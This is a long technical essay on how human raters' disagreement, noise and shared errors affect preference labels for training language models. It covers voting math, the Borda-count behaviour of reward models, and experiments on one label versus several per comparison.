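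For the app, individual ratings changed a lot between wordings, but the changes cancelled out, so a larger panel would give a stable average under either wording. For the reactor, the average fell by 15 points. A thousand raters who saw only one wording would produce a very precise average that was still about 15 points from the other wording's average. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. The first reactor prompt mentions overriding controls and "ignoring alarms", while the second mentions maximising power output, so some raters may have seen a real difference.

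Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases in PRISM where one person scored identical answers from the same model at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. One rater scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave an accurate explanation of geocaching 89 points and then 15.

The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to "non-attitudes", where the rater had no real preference, 14 to preferences constructed on the spot, four to confusion or inattention, and one to a real but unsettled view. In one case of a constructed preference, a rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The four labels are interpretations. The researchers used the type of content as one of their criteria, so it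 is not surprising that they classed all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. Careless clicking would produce the same scores. Because the researchers selected the 44 cases for their large gaps, the cases show that such swings happen but not how often.

Scores can also exaggerate how much a rater's inconsistency matters for preference learning. A rater who marks everything 20 points lower on Tuesday looks inconsistent, but she would still choose the same answers in a comparison.

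The students in the study by Dsouza and Kovatchev gave verdicts closer to those used in training. Each student both compared the answers and scored them from 1 to 5. A student's scores implied the same preference as her choice 60% of the time, counting a tie as a verdict of its own. Two students who compared the same answers agreed 59% of the time. Kappa was 0.50 between a student's scores and her choices and 0.40 between two students, so by that measure students agreed with themselves somewhat more than with each other.

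The students may have changed their minds, or the two formats may have drawn out different judgements. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people can choose A over B but rate B higher. We can't separate these explanations because no student repeated a task in the same format. A fairer baseline for a student's agreement with herself would be how often one student's choices agree with another student's scores, since the format changes in both comparisons. If students still agreed with themselves more than with each other, the difference would reflect a stable preference or a stable way of reading the question.

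### Does inconsistency lean one way?

Random inconsistency would cancel out over enough raters. Ghafouri and colleagues claim that it leans towards milder judgements of harm. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater a and theme t:

$$\text{ratio}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s scores within theme } t}{\text{expected variance of } a\text{'s scores on the same number of random prompts}}$$

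A ratio of 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. Raters with higher ratios gave lower harm scores (correlation −0.65). The half of raters with lower ratios scored prompts 13.2 points higher on average than the other half.

This ratio does not measure whether a rater would give the same prompt the same score twice. A person who gives one privacy prompt 20 points and another 90 may be distinguishing a harmless request from a dangerous one. Severity may also lower variance mechanically, since someone who scores every prompt in a theme between 90 and 100 has little room to vary. Dividing by the rater's variance on random prompts may only partly correct for this. The correlation could therefore arise even if every rater would give the same scores a second time.

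The same doubt applies to the paper's most striking result, that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. In an appendix, they report that 17 prompts changed verdict when the panels came only from the low-ratio half, and 11 when they came only from the high-ratio half. The 18.6% could be 17 of about 91 prompts or all 28 of about 150, so it is unclear which comparison it describes. Either way, keeping only the stricter raters is bound to change some verdicts. The experiment doesn't show that the new verdicts are more valid, and the filter may have removed a real difference of opinion about harm.

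The data give reason to doubt that a few bad raters cause the problem. The ratios varied continuously, with no separate cluster of unreliable people. Differences between themes explained more of the variation than differences between raters. Age, education, politics and similar traits explained almost none of it, so a developer could not remove much of it by screening applicants on those traits.

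Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the objection that inconsistencies average out at scale by arguing that some are systematic. The reactor prompts support their reply, but the app prompts support the objection. They accept that statistical models with separate parameters for each rater could capture many of the patterns. Even so, they argue that the remedy should depend on the problem. Verdicts with no preference behind them should be excluded or count for less, while verdicts that depend on wording call for a better question.

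They answer the objection that raters are merely inattentive by saying that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, although someone can pass a check and lose concentration ten minutes later. They also reply to the suggestion that human feedback will matter less as models learn from rewards that a computer can verify, saying that it remains central to safety training and evaluation.

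They largely concede the objection that matters most for developers, which is that it is still unknown how common these problems are in other datasets and how much the problems affect the trained models. They also did not test whether filtering or reweighting raters improves a reward model.

### How the question shapes the disagreement

A rater can be consistent and still answer a different question from the one the developer intended. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one person takes "helpful" to mean informative, another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and a third wants something she can act on. Each would give the same verdicts next week, so repeating the task would not expose the misunderstanding. Interviews might expose it, and so might a statistical check for questions that work differently in different groups.

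Dsouza and Kovatchev asked students to judge "quality" without defining it, to encourage personal interpretations. Some of the disagreement they measured therefore came from the instructions, and a team with a detailed rubric might see less disagreement.

The format also affected which items divided the students most sharply. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if two students' verdicts were at least three points apart. The overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was 0.25, where 1 means that the same items were ambiguous in both. It would have been somewhat above 0.1 if ambiguity in one format were independent of ambiguity in the other. So a few items were ambiguous in both formats, but most of the ambiguous items were ambiguous in only one. A comparison that divides raters may therefore not be inherently divisive, and asking about it differently is an alternative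 to hiring more people.

However, combining the formats did not settle the ambiguous items. When the researchers pooled the preferences implied by the scores with the direct comparisons, they had four verdicts on each pair instead of two. On the pairs where the direct comparisons had been far apart, Krippendorff's alpha rose from −0.69 to −0.11. It started strongly negative because these were pairs on which two people had disagreed. Random verdicts would produce an alpha of roughly zero, so the extra verdicts did not reveal a consensus on those pairs. But they came from the same two students, and new raters might have agreed.

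Dsouza and Kovatchev also replaced the students with eight small language models. They took as each model's preference the answer to which it assigned the higher probability as a continuation of the conversation. Most of the pairs of models they tested agreed with a weighted kappa above 0.8, compared with 0.43 for the students. Yet the items that divided the models were almost never those that divided people, with an overlap below 0.07. Models' answers when asked how hard an item would be to judge did not predict human disagreement either. All these models date from 2024 or earlier and had at most 8 billion parameters, so current models may do better. But AI raters can agree because they were trained similarly, so their agreement does not show that people would agree. In this experiment, adding another model would have made the data look more consistent without identifying the comparisons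 on which people differ.

Raters who would accept either of two answers can still disagree when they have to choose one. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee et al., 2026) gives the example of the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. Each year is acceptable on some reading of the question, so a rater who must choose one may pick either.

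Chua and colleagues showed 20 Malaysian participants questions about contested local issues, such as religion and language policy at work. Each question came with three AI-written answers, and participants could accept any number of them. Three people judged each of the 107 questions. On 79% of the questions, at least two answers were each accepted by at least two of the three people. Keeping only the most popular answer to these questions would discard others that a majority also accepted.

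The 79% is weaker evidence of shared judgement than it seems. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged (65%). If each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would have met the same test. A stricter test gives a similar result. All three people accepted two or more of the same answers on 21.5% of the questions, compared with about 18% expected by chance, and that difference is well within sampling error for 107 questions. Chua and colleagues describe 79% as a likely lower bound because people sometimes judged issues outside their own experience, but these figures don't show that participants agreed on which answers were acceptable.

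Individual participants' responses are more informative. In 70% of cases, a participant accepted more than one answer to the same question. If forced to choose, she would often have been deciding between two answers she considered acceptable, and her choice might have rested on a slight or passing preference. The result is limited because the researchers chose questions likely to have several acceptable answers, and because someone who accepts two answers may still firmly prefer one. But it identifies a kind of disagreement that another forced choice would do little to explain, and that an option to accept both answers would reveal directly.

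### How much of the disagreement is noise

Together, these studies show that raters sometimes contradict themselves and that many disagreements have a plausible cause other than error, but they don't establish what share of disagreement is noise. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion implies that the share is small. Dsouza and Kovatchev's results could suggest the opposite, since a student's verdict changed 40% of the time when the format changed, and verdicts differed between students 41% of the time. Neither study measured how often raters change their verdict when they see the same comparison again in the same format.

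That measurement would answer the question quite directly. Let p_i be the chance that rater i chooses answer A each time she judges a particular comparison, and let p̄ be the average over all raters. The chance that two random raters disagree, and the chance that one random rater disagrees with herself on two occasions, are

$$D_{\text{between}} = 2\bar p(1-\bar p), \qquad D_{\text{within}} = \text{average of } 2p_i(1-p_i)$$

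Subtracting one from the other gives

$$D_{\text{between}} = D_{\text{within}} + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

The variance is zero if all raters have the same tendency, and large if some reliably choose A and others reliably choose B. The relation also holds for averages over many comparisons, so dividing D_within by D_between gives the share of disagreement that comes from slips and instability.

Raters disagreed 28% of the time on the Reddit summaries. All of that disagreement would be noise if the same raters reversed their own verdicts 28% of the time, half would be noise if they did so 14% of the time, and none would be if they never did. With a thousand repeated comparisons, the 95% margin of error on the share that is noise would be about eight percentage points, taking the 28% as known.

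The repeats need not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5% to 8% of her items again, which in their example adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They suggest placing at least 20 other items in between and preferably repeating the items in a different session. A longer gap is better because a rater who remembers her first verdict may repeat it and appear more stable than she is. The first set of repeats should keep the same wording and answer order. A separate set with the order reversed or the question reworded would then show whether order or wording shifts raters' judgments in the same direction, which identical repeats cannot detect.

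Even with these data, a stable verdict may reflect a factual mistake rather than a considered preference. A rater who believes Jacob Zuma is still president of South Africa will choose the wrong answer every time, and the formula will count her error as a stable difference of opinion. To distinguish her from a rater who knows the facts but dislikes hedged answers, a developer has to ask for her reasons or check the answer with an expert.

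## What averaging over raters removes and what it leaves

When several raters judge the same comparison, their independent errors tend to cancel out, but the errors they share remain no matter how many people vote. When raters want different things, counting votes still produces a ranking, but that ranking depends on how the developer combines the votes and which answers the raters saw.

### Independent errors

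Suppose a comparison has a right answer, each rater finds it with probability p, and raters err independently. For an odd number of raters K, the majority is right with probability

$$P_K = \sum_{j=(K+1)/2}^{K} \binom{K}{j}\, p^{\,j} (1-p)^{K-j}$$

With three raters this is p³ + 3p²(1 − p), the chance that all three are right plus the chance that exactly two are.

Two more raters can change the verdict only if the first K were one vote apart. If the wrong side leads by one, both newcomers must be right to overturn it. If the right side leads by one, both must be wrong to spoil it. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives the gain:

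$$P_{K+2} - P_K = \binom{K}{(K+1)/2}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^{(K+1)/2}\,(2p-1)$$

The gain is positive when p is above one half and negative when p is below it. As K grows, the share of right votes settles near p, so the majority is eventually almost always right in the first case and almost always wrong in the second. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785.

Starting from an odd number of raters, majority voting becomes more accurate only when raters are added in pairs. If each rater is right with probability p, two raters with a coin toss to settle ties are right with probability p² + p(1 − p) = p, the same as one rater. Likewise, the majority of MultiPref's four raters is no more accurate than the majority of three, although the fourth vote helps show how divided people are.

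The 72% agreement on the Reddit summaries corresponds to a p of about 0.83 if all comparisons are equally hard and errors are independent. The majority then matches a new rater's verdict with probability P_K p + (1 − P_K)(1 − p):

| Raters | Majority is right | Majority matches a new rater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 72% |
| 3 | 92% | 78% |
| 5 | 96% | 81% |
| 7 | 98% | 82% |
| No limit | 100% | 83% |

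The last figure in the right-hand column is the accuracy ceiling for this pattern of disagreement. Three raters get more than halfway to it, and each additional pair of raters adds less accuracy.

If instead raters are unanimous on 44% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest, the majority vote of three hundred raters matches a new rater no more often than a single rater does. One rater is enough to give the answer on the unanimous comparisons, and each new panel's majority is random on the others. How much a developer gains from repeated labelling therefore depends on how the disagreement is spread over the comparisons.

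### A majority of three against the researchers

Stiennon and colleagues found that using the majority vote of three raters instead of one rater's label raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% on the Reddit summaries. This is close to the 78% predicted if all comparisons are equally difficult, but that prediction is for agreement with a new rater from the same pool. Gooding and Mansoor cite the 77% as an improvement in the raters' agreement with one another, which is a different quantity. The original paper's appendix also reports 77% agreement between single raters and researchers on summaries that all came from one model. On those summaries, one rater matched the researchers as often as the majority of three did elsewhere, so the benefit of voting may well depend on which comparisons are measured.

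The rise from 72% to 77% also has no margin of error, though related agreement rates in the same appendix have margins of two to four points. A margin of four points around 77% would run from 73% to 81%, nearly the whole range between the two patterns. The result is consistent with much of the disagreement being independent error, but it is weak evidence of that.

The researchers had also trained the raters to match the researchers' own judgements, and kept only raters who agreed with them often enough. A majority of such raters should come closer to the researchers' standard than a single rater would, which is what a developer wants if raters stand in for the designers. But if the researchers consistently missed something, the raters may have learned to miss it too, and the majority would repeat that error more reliably than one rater did.

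Stiennon and colleagues still collected one verdict on most comparisons, because they wanted as many comparisons as possible.

### Errors that raters share

Suppose each rater estimates how much better A is than B, and the estimate equals the true difference plus an error. Let every error have variance s², and let any two raters' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, divided by K²:

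$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{K s^2 + K(K-1)\rho s^2}{K^2} = \frac{s^2}{K}\big[1 + (K-1)\rho\big]$$

Independent raters would have an average error with variance s² divided by their number. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent raters who would be as informative as the K actual ones:

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

As K grows, this effective number of raters approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

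| Raters | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| No limit | 20 | 10 | 3.3 |

If raters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, ten raters are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and adding ninety more raises that by about half a rater. Even a correlation of 0.05, which a small project would struggle to detect, makes a hundred raters equivalent to about seventeen independent ones.

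The formula is exact for the average of the votes, but how often the majority is right also depends on how the shared errors are spread across comparisons. Suppose each rater is right 90% of the time on nine comparisons out of ten. On the tenth, one answer contains a false claim that sounds convincing, and each rater is right only 20% of the time. Raters are then right 83% of the time overall, as before, but their errors have a correlation of 0.31.

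| Raters | Independent errors | With the misleading tenth | On the misleading tenth only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 83% | 20% |
| 3 | 92% | 89% | 10% |
| 5 | 96% | 90% | 6% |
| No limit | 100% | 90% | 0% |

Most of the benefit comes with the third rater, and overall accuracy levels off at 90%. On the misleading comparisons, the jury theorem works in reverse, so a larger panel chooses the false answer more consistently. A reward model trained on those labels would be trained more consistently to reward convincing falsehoods. With one rater per comparison, a fifth of the labels on these comparisons would have favored the true answer.

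Agreement between raters gives no warning of this, because shared errors raise it. Two raters disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability

$$1 - \text{agreement} = 2p(1-p)(1-\rho)$$

In the example, raters agree 81% of the time, compared with 72% if their errors were independent. An agreement rate of 72% could come from raters who are right 83% of the time with independent errors, or from raters who are right 70% of the time with errors that have a correlation of one third. In the second case, a panel of any size would count as no more than three independent raters. To tell the two cases apart, a developer needs verdicts from a source that doesn't share the raters' errors, such as an expert who checks the facts.

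*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies this kind of check to panels of AI raters and finds that nine raters count as two independent ones. Under the formula above, that corresponds to an average error correlation of about 0.44. The study used 1,000 items with known labels and three possible verdicts. It estimated how often each rater gave each verdict for each true label. It then simulated 10,000 votes on every item, using raters with the same error rates but independent errors, and compared the simulated majority's accuracy with the real majority's.

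Judges can also err together because an item is hard. To allow for this, the study ran the simulation separately for items with different amounts of disagreement among the judges. Disagreement is an imperfect measure of difficulty, since an item looks easy if every judge confidently makes the same mistake on it. The judges were also AI models, which often have similar training, so the result doesn't measure the correlation among human raters. But it shows that the number of judges on a panel can be a very poor guide to how much independent evidence the panel provides.

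### When the majority is narrow

On a split comparison nobody is wrong, so p becomes the share of people who prefer the more popular answer, rather than measuring a rater's accuracy. The jury theorem then gives the chance that a panel identifies the more popular answer.

If 55% of people prefer A, a majority vote of five raters picks A only 59% of the time. With 101 raters, it picks A about 84% of the time, and reaching 95% takes roughly 270. Adding raters only makes the vote more likely to identify the slightly larger side. The resulting label is the same as if everyone preferred A, so it doesn't record that 45% prefer B.

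Majority labels also exaggerate the difference in scores here, as they do on the South African question. A reward model fit to every vote learns a difference of 0.2, while one trained on many such comparisons, each labeled by the majority of a 101-rater panel, learns a difference of about 1.7.

The policy then magnifies the difference. With a KL penalty of τ = 0.1, a difference of 0.2 multiplies the odds of A over B by about 7, and a difference of 1.7 multiplies them by more than ten million. So keeping every vote protects the minority much better, but only partly. Even then, a policy that started equally likely to give either answer would give A 88% of the time, although barely more than half of people prefer it.

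Vote totals also don't show who is in the minority. Suppose a hundred comparisons each split 55 to 45, and a policy always gives the popular answer. If different people dissent each time, everyone gets their preferred answer about 55 times, but if the same people always dissent, 45% of users never get theirs. The second case is plausible when one stable taste, such as a preference for short answers, decides many comparisons. Adding raters makes each total more precise, but the developer can't tell the two cases apart without recording who cast each vote.

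### Pooled votes and the Borda count

A reward model has to rank many possible answers to a prompt, so it combines votes across comparisons as well as within them. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out the ranking that results when raters differ and the model's input doesn't show who cast each vote. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a vote but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity or the criterion the rater had in mind.

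They proved that the Bradley-Terry loss ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. If p(a, b) is the share of raters who prefer a to b, the Borda count of a is the average of p(a, b) over the alternatives b. The reason is visible at the point where the loss is lowest. Setting the derivative with respect to the score r(a) to zero gives

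$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a, c)$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a if a meets every other answer once, and the right side is the number a actually gets on average. Raising r(a) raises the left side, so an answer that wins more often must have a higher score.

This can put the favourite of most raters in second place. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three answers, which is easier to follow if we imagine a brief, a medium and a long reply:

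| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Brief | Medium | Long |
| 30% | Medium | Long | Brief |
| 10% | Long | Medium | Brief |

The brief reply beats both the medium and the long reply 60 to 40, and the medium reply beats the long one 90 to 10. On average, the brief reply wins 60% of its votes, the medium reply 65% and the long one 25%. The reward model therefore ranks the medium reply first, even though 60% of raters prefer the brief one. Its three fitted scores predict that only 46% of raters prefer the brief reply to the medium one.

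More raters don't correct this, because the calculation already assumes unlimited votes. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) bounds the error in an estimated Borda count when n people each judge d pairs. The bound shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so a larger pool brings the estimate closer to the same Borda ranking. Extra pairs from each person tighten the bound only up to a point, which is about 100 pairs per person if ten answers are equally common in the data. After that, only adding people tightens it further.

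Whether a Borda ranking is a bad outcome depends on the goal. A developer who must give everyone the same answer might reasonably prefer the medium reply because it is nobody's last choice. But the developer didn't deliberately choose it, and the result can change for reasons unrelated to the raters.

One such reason is the selection of answers to compare. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that the ranking follows a Borda count weighted by how often each answer appears in the data, and that this also holds for direct preference optimisation. In the example, the medium reply leads because it easily beats the long one. If long replies made up less than a quarter of the sampled answers, the brief reply would come first, even with the same raters and opinions.

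An answer that no rater ranks first can decide which answer wins. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two prefer red to green and green to blue, and three prefer blue to red and red to green. Red gets the highest Borda score, with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2. All five people prefer red to green, so green cannot win, but without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two. In RLHF the set of options is vast, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the model changes as developers collect data. New raters who judge a newer model's answers may therefore shift the ranking of older answers without disagreeing with earlier raters.

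Training on majority labels can rank a different reply first than training on individual votes. Suppose panels of K raters judge each pair of replies many times, and only the majority label enters the loss. With panels of three, the brief reply's 60% becomes 65% and the medium reply's 90% becomes 97%, and the medium reply still comes first. With panels of five, the figures are 68% and 99%, and the brief reply overtakes it. Larger panels widen the brief reply's lead, because a reply that most raters prefer to each alternative wins nearly every majority label once panels are large enough. In this example, repeated labelling changes which reply the model ranks highest only if the developer discards the minority votes. Keeping all five votes to improve calibration leaves the medium reply first.

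These reversals happen only when the Bradley-Terry model can't represent the raters' preferences. Given the 60% and the 90%, the model implies that 93% of raters prefer the brief reply to the long one, but only 60% do. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) confirms that RLHF finds the answer that beats all others by majority vote when the model fits, but may not when it doesn't. The proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues also assumes that raters see random pairs and that the reward model can give each answer any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a linear reward model can't reproduce the Borda count. Real reward models are more flexible, but they use the same parameters for every prompt, so the Borda ranking probably only approximates what they learn.

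According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Xiao and colleagues showed in 2025 that RLHF does respect pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. In the simplest case, each pair of texts appears only once and so has one winner, and an answer that wins all its pairs has the most wins. But which answer wins depends on who happened to judge each pair. A large reward model also generalises from one pair to similar pairs that other people judged, so its training data lie between single verdicts and the repeated votes of the Borda theorem.

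### What comparisons cannot show

A vote records which answer a rater prefers, but not how much the choice matters to her. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The information slightly annoys these users but greatly helps the minority who need it. Most votes still go against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

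They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited votes. Suppose answer A is worth 0 to everybody. In one population, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so it is better on average. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, so it is worse on average. Both populations split 50–50, so a learner that sees only the votes must treat them the same. To distinguish them, the developer would have to ask a different question, such as how strong each preference is, and then decide how to compare responses from different people.

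Pooling works well when the disagreement is noise. If each rater's valuation of an answer equals a common value plus a random error, and the errors are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit. But even random errors can be distributed differently for different answers. For example, raters may be much less certain about a technical answer than about a simple one.

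The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example with three replies, the 60% who like brief replies could claim to prefer long replies to medium ones. The medium reply would then win only 35% of its votes on average, and the brief reply would come first. Ordinary paid raters have little reason to coordinate like this, but users giving feedback on a product they care about might.

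### What a learner gains from each vote

Cheng and colleagues work out, for a simple learner, how much a given number of votes improves the model when raters do share one standard and err independently. Each item has a list of features x, which for a comparison could be the differences between two answers, A and B, in length, accuracy and so on. A list of weights θ turns the features into a score difference θ·x, and each rater independently chooses A with probability σ(θ·x). The direction of θ determines how the learner ranks answers, and its magnitude determines how confident the predicted probabilities are.

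With n comparisons and K raters on each, the variance of the estimated direction is a rate divided by n. The table gives the rates for large K and normally distributed features. The noise model is wrong if, for example, the learner assumes the logistic curve but raters' choices follow a different one.

| Training data | Noise model | Rate for the ranking direction | Size of the scores, relative to the truth |
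|---|---|---|---|
| Every vote | Right | 1/K | 1 |
| Majority labels | Right for single votes | 1/√K | grows as √K |
| Every vote | Wrong | constant | constant |
| Majority labels | Wrong | 1/√K | grows as √K |

Majority labels lose information because, for most comparisons, the majority is predictable. A large panel would return the same label whether 80% or 95% of raters preferred A. With K raters per comparison, the label is uncertain, and therefore informative about the size of the score difference, only when the true share preferring A is within about 1/√K of one half. As K grows, a smaller fraction of comparisons falls within this range.

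Reducing votes to a majority label loses considerable information even with three raters. Fisher information measures how precisely data determine an unknown quantity, in this case the score difference on one comparison. When raters are almost evenly divided, a majority label from three people carries as much information as 2.25 separate votes. When they split 83 to 17, it carries as much as 1.4 votes, and at 95 to 5 it carries only about half as much as a single rater's vote. These figures assume that the learner accounts for the label being a majority of three votes.

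Without knowing how many raters voted, the learner can't recover the size of the scores. Cheng and colleagues prove that the same majority labels could have come from a small panel of reliable raters or a large panel of unreliable ones. A dataset should therefore include the individual votes or, if it contains only majority labels, at least state how many people voted.

The advantage of separate votes also depends on how many comparisons are close. When most are close, majority labels are almost as efficient as separate votes. When very few are close, adding raters can make a learner trained on majority labels less stable, because the labels become so consistent that the scores grow without limit. Cheng and colleagues tested the theory on images, including a set with about 50 labels per image. On the full set, the two methods gave nearly the same results because raters were unanimous on more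 than 80% of the images. On 441 images where no more than 90% of raters agreed, separate votes produced more accurate and better calibrated predictions.

A wrong noise model limits separate votes in a different way. The variance has two parts, V from the randomness of individual votes and L from the mismatch between the assumed curve and the real one:

$$\text{variance} \approx \frac{1}{n}\left(L + \frac{V}{K}\right)$$

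More raters reduce only the second part. One remedy is to estimate the real curve, or each rater's reliability, from the data. In the theory, a good enough estimate restores the faster rate of 1/K.

### Spending a fixed number of votes

These rates compare different numbers of raters on the same comparisons. A developer usually has to choose between more votes on each comparison and more comparisons. With N votes in total there are n = N/K comparisons, so each rate has to be multiplied by K/N:

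| Training data | Variance with N votes in total | Five raters per comparison instead of one |
|---|---|---|
| Every vote, right noise model | 1/N | no change |
| Majority labels | √K/N | about 2.2 times the variance |
| Every vote, wrong noise model | (KL + V)/N | up to 5 times the variance |

None of these cases favours repeated labelling. With a budget of 40,000 votes, judging 40,000 comparisons once each is at least as good as judging 8,000 comparisons five times each, and usually better. The calculation ignores constants, and the √K describes large panels better than small ones. For small panels, the Fisher information is a better guide, and it also favours single labels. A majority label from three votes on one comparison carries at most 2.25 votes' worth of information, compared with three for votes on separate comparisons.

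The conclusion can change if each new comparison has a cost besides the raters' time. If that cost equals f votes, a comparison with K raters costs f + K votes. When the loss uses every vote and the noise model is right, the variance for a given budget is proportional to 1 + f/K, so additional raters help. With majority labels, it is proportional to (f + K)/√K, which is lowest when K equals f. If writing a realistic prompt and producing two good answers costs as much as five votes, about five raters per comparison would be best. A project with plenty of prompts and a model that writes answers cheaply has an f well below one, and should collect one vote per comparison.

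If raters share errors, extra votes on a comparison would help even less than the table suggests. If raters have different weights because their tastes differ, there is no single θ to estimate, and the estimate is a compromise between them, however precise it is. The learner is also linear, so training experiments are needed to determine how far the rates carry over to a large language model.

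## Whether extra labels per comparison improve the trained model

Collecting several labels on each comparison costs more money if the set of comparisons is fixed. Under a fixed budget, each repeated label means one fewer new comparison. In the calculations for simple learners, one vote per comparison works better under a fixed budget, but large neural networks may behave differently, so the question needs training experiments.

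The experiments mostly agree with the calculations. Extra labels help a little when the set of comparisons is fixed and usually hurt when each one replaces a new comparison. However, the clearest results come from tasks with right answers, and there is much less evidence from human preferences.

### One label or three

Chen, Yu and Bowman (*Clean or Annotate*, 2021) compared several ways of allocating 12,000 labels. Their four tasks were to decide whether a statement is offensive, whether one sentence follows from another, what sentiment a sentence expresses, and which words in a news article answer a question. The public datasets they used already had several human labels for each example, so they could simulate collecting fewer labels by drawing only some of them.

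One option was to label 12,000 examples once each. Another was to label 4,000 examples three times each and train on the majority label. A third was to train on 12,000 examples with the datasets' final labels, which typically combine three to five people's judgements. This would cost at least three times as much, but comparing it with the first option shows what extra labels add when the examples stay the same. A fourth option, targeted relabelling, spent most of the budget on single labels and the rest on checking suspicious ones.

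The table gives the average score over up to three models, the largest of which had 750 million parameters.

| Task | 4,000 examples, three labels each | 12,000 examples, one label each | 10,000 examples, 1,000 of them relabelled | 12,000 examples, final labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 80.4 | 81.5 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| Inference between sentences | 56.9 | 58.7 | 59.1 | 59.6 |
| Sentiment | 59.8 | 61.3 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
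| Answers in news articles | 26.9 | 28.6 | 29.2 | 30.1 |

When the total number of labels was fixed, models trained on three labels per example scored lower on every task than models trained on one, by 1.1 to 1.8 points. Better labels on the same examples raised the score by 0.5 to 1.5 points.

Some of these gaps are small compared with the variation between training runs. The standard deviation was about 0.5 points on the first two tasks, 1.5 on sentiment and 4.5 on the news articles, so the last row means little by itself. But in all eleven combinations of task and model, the 12,000 final labels came first, the 12,000 single labels second and the 4,000 examples last.

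In the table, going from 4,000 to 12,000 examples, with several labels on each, added 1.6 to 3.2 points. Going from one label to several on the same 12,000 examples added 0.5 to 1.5 points. Tripling the number of examples therefore added two to three times as many points as multiplying the labels per example by three or slightly more.

This comparison leaves out the cost of obtaining the examples. If each new example cost as much to obtain as five labels, the budget for 4,000 examples with three labels each would buy only about 5,300 examples with one label, not 12,000. Repeated labelling would then mean giving up about 1,300 examples instead of 8,000, and it might well produce the better model.

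### Relabelling the suspicious examples

The fourth option was nearly always at least as good as single labels on average. Chen and colleagues first trained a model on 10,000 single labels. They then picked the 1,000 examples with the largest loss, bought two more labels for each, took the majority and trained again. The idea is that a model learns correct labels sooner than wrong ones, so a label it still fits badly after some training is more likely to be an error. On the sentiment task, 57% of the labels chosen this way differed from the final label.

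The gain over single labels was only 0.1 to 0.7 points, but it depended on choosing the right examples to relabel. When Chen and colleagues relabelled 1,000 random examples instead, one of the models did worse than with single labels on all four tasks. They also found that using a somewhat larger share of the labels for checking would have been better on the sentiment task, with 8,000 examples labelled once and 2,000 of them relabelled.

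A developer can also deal with errors without buying second labels. One method Chen and colleagues tested adds a network layer that learns how often raters confuse one category with another, then removes that layer after training. Using 12,000 single labels, it scored 81.8 on offensive language and 59.2 on inference, slightly better than targeted relabelling. It did worse than relabelling on sentiment and did not apply to the news articles.

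Targeted relabelling would be riskier with preferences. A large loss on a comparison means that the rater chose the answer that the reward model scores lower, which can happen because of a careless click or a considered minority preference. If most raters like long answers, the method would pick out the verdicts of people who prefer short ones, and two more votes would usually overrule them. The new label would look like a correction even though nobody had made a mistake. Keeping all three votes would preserve the minority verdict, but the developer would still spend the extra money on comparisons that more votes can't settle.

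### When repeated labels won

The question is older than language models. Chen and colleagues cite 2008 work by Sheng and co-authors, who proposed choosing which examples to relabel by predicting how much the new label would change the model. They also describe a result by Khetan and a co-author, who estimated raters' errors with a statistical model. For a given budget, single labels did better than repeated ones unless raters were so unreliable that label quality fell below a threshold.

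The rates for simple learners have no such threshold, since one vote per comparison is at least as good as several, however noisy the votes are. One possible reason for the difference is that those rates assume a learner that averages out errors across similar examples. A large network can memorise individual wrong labels, so the number of them in the training set matters. Another possible reason is that new examples become less useful once a model has seen enough of them, so a project with plenty of data but poor labels may gain little from labelling more comparisons.

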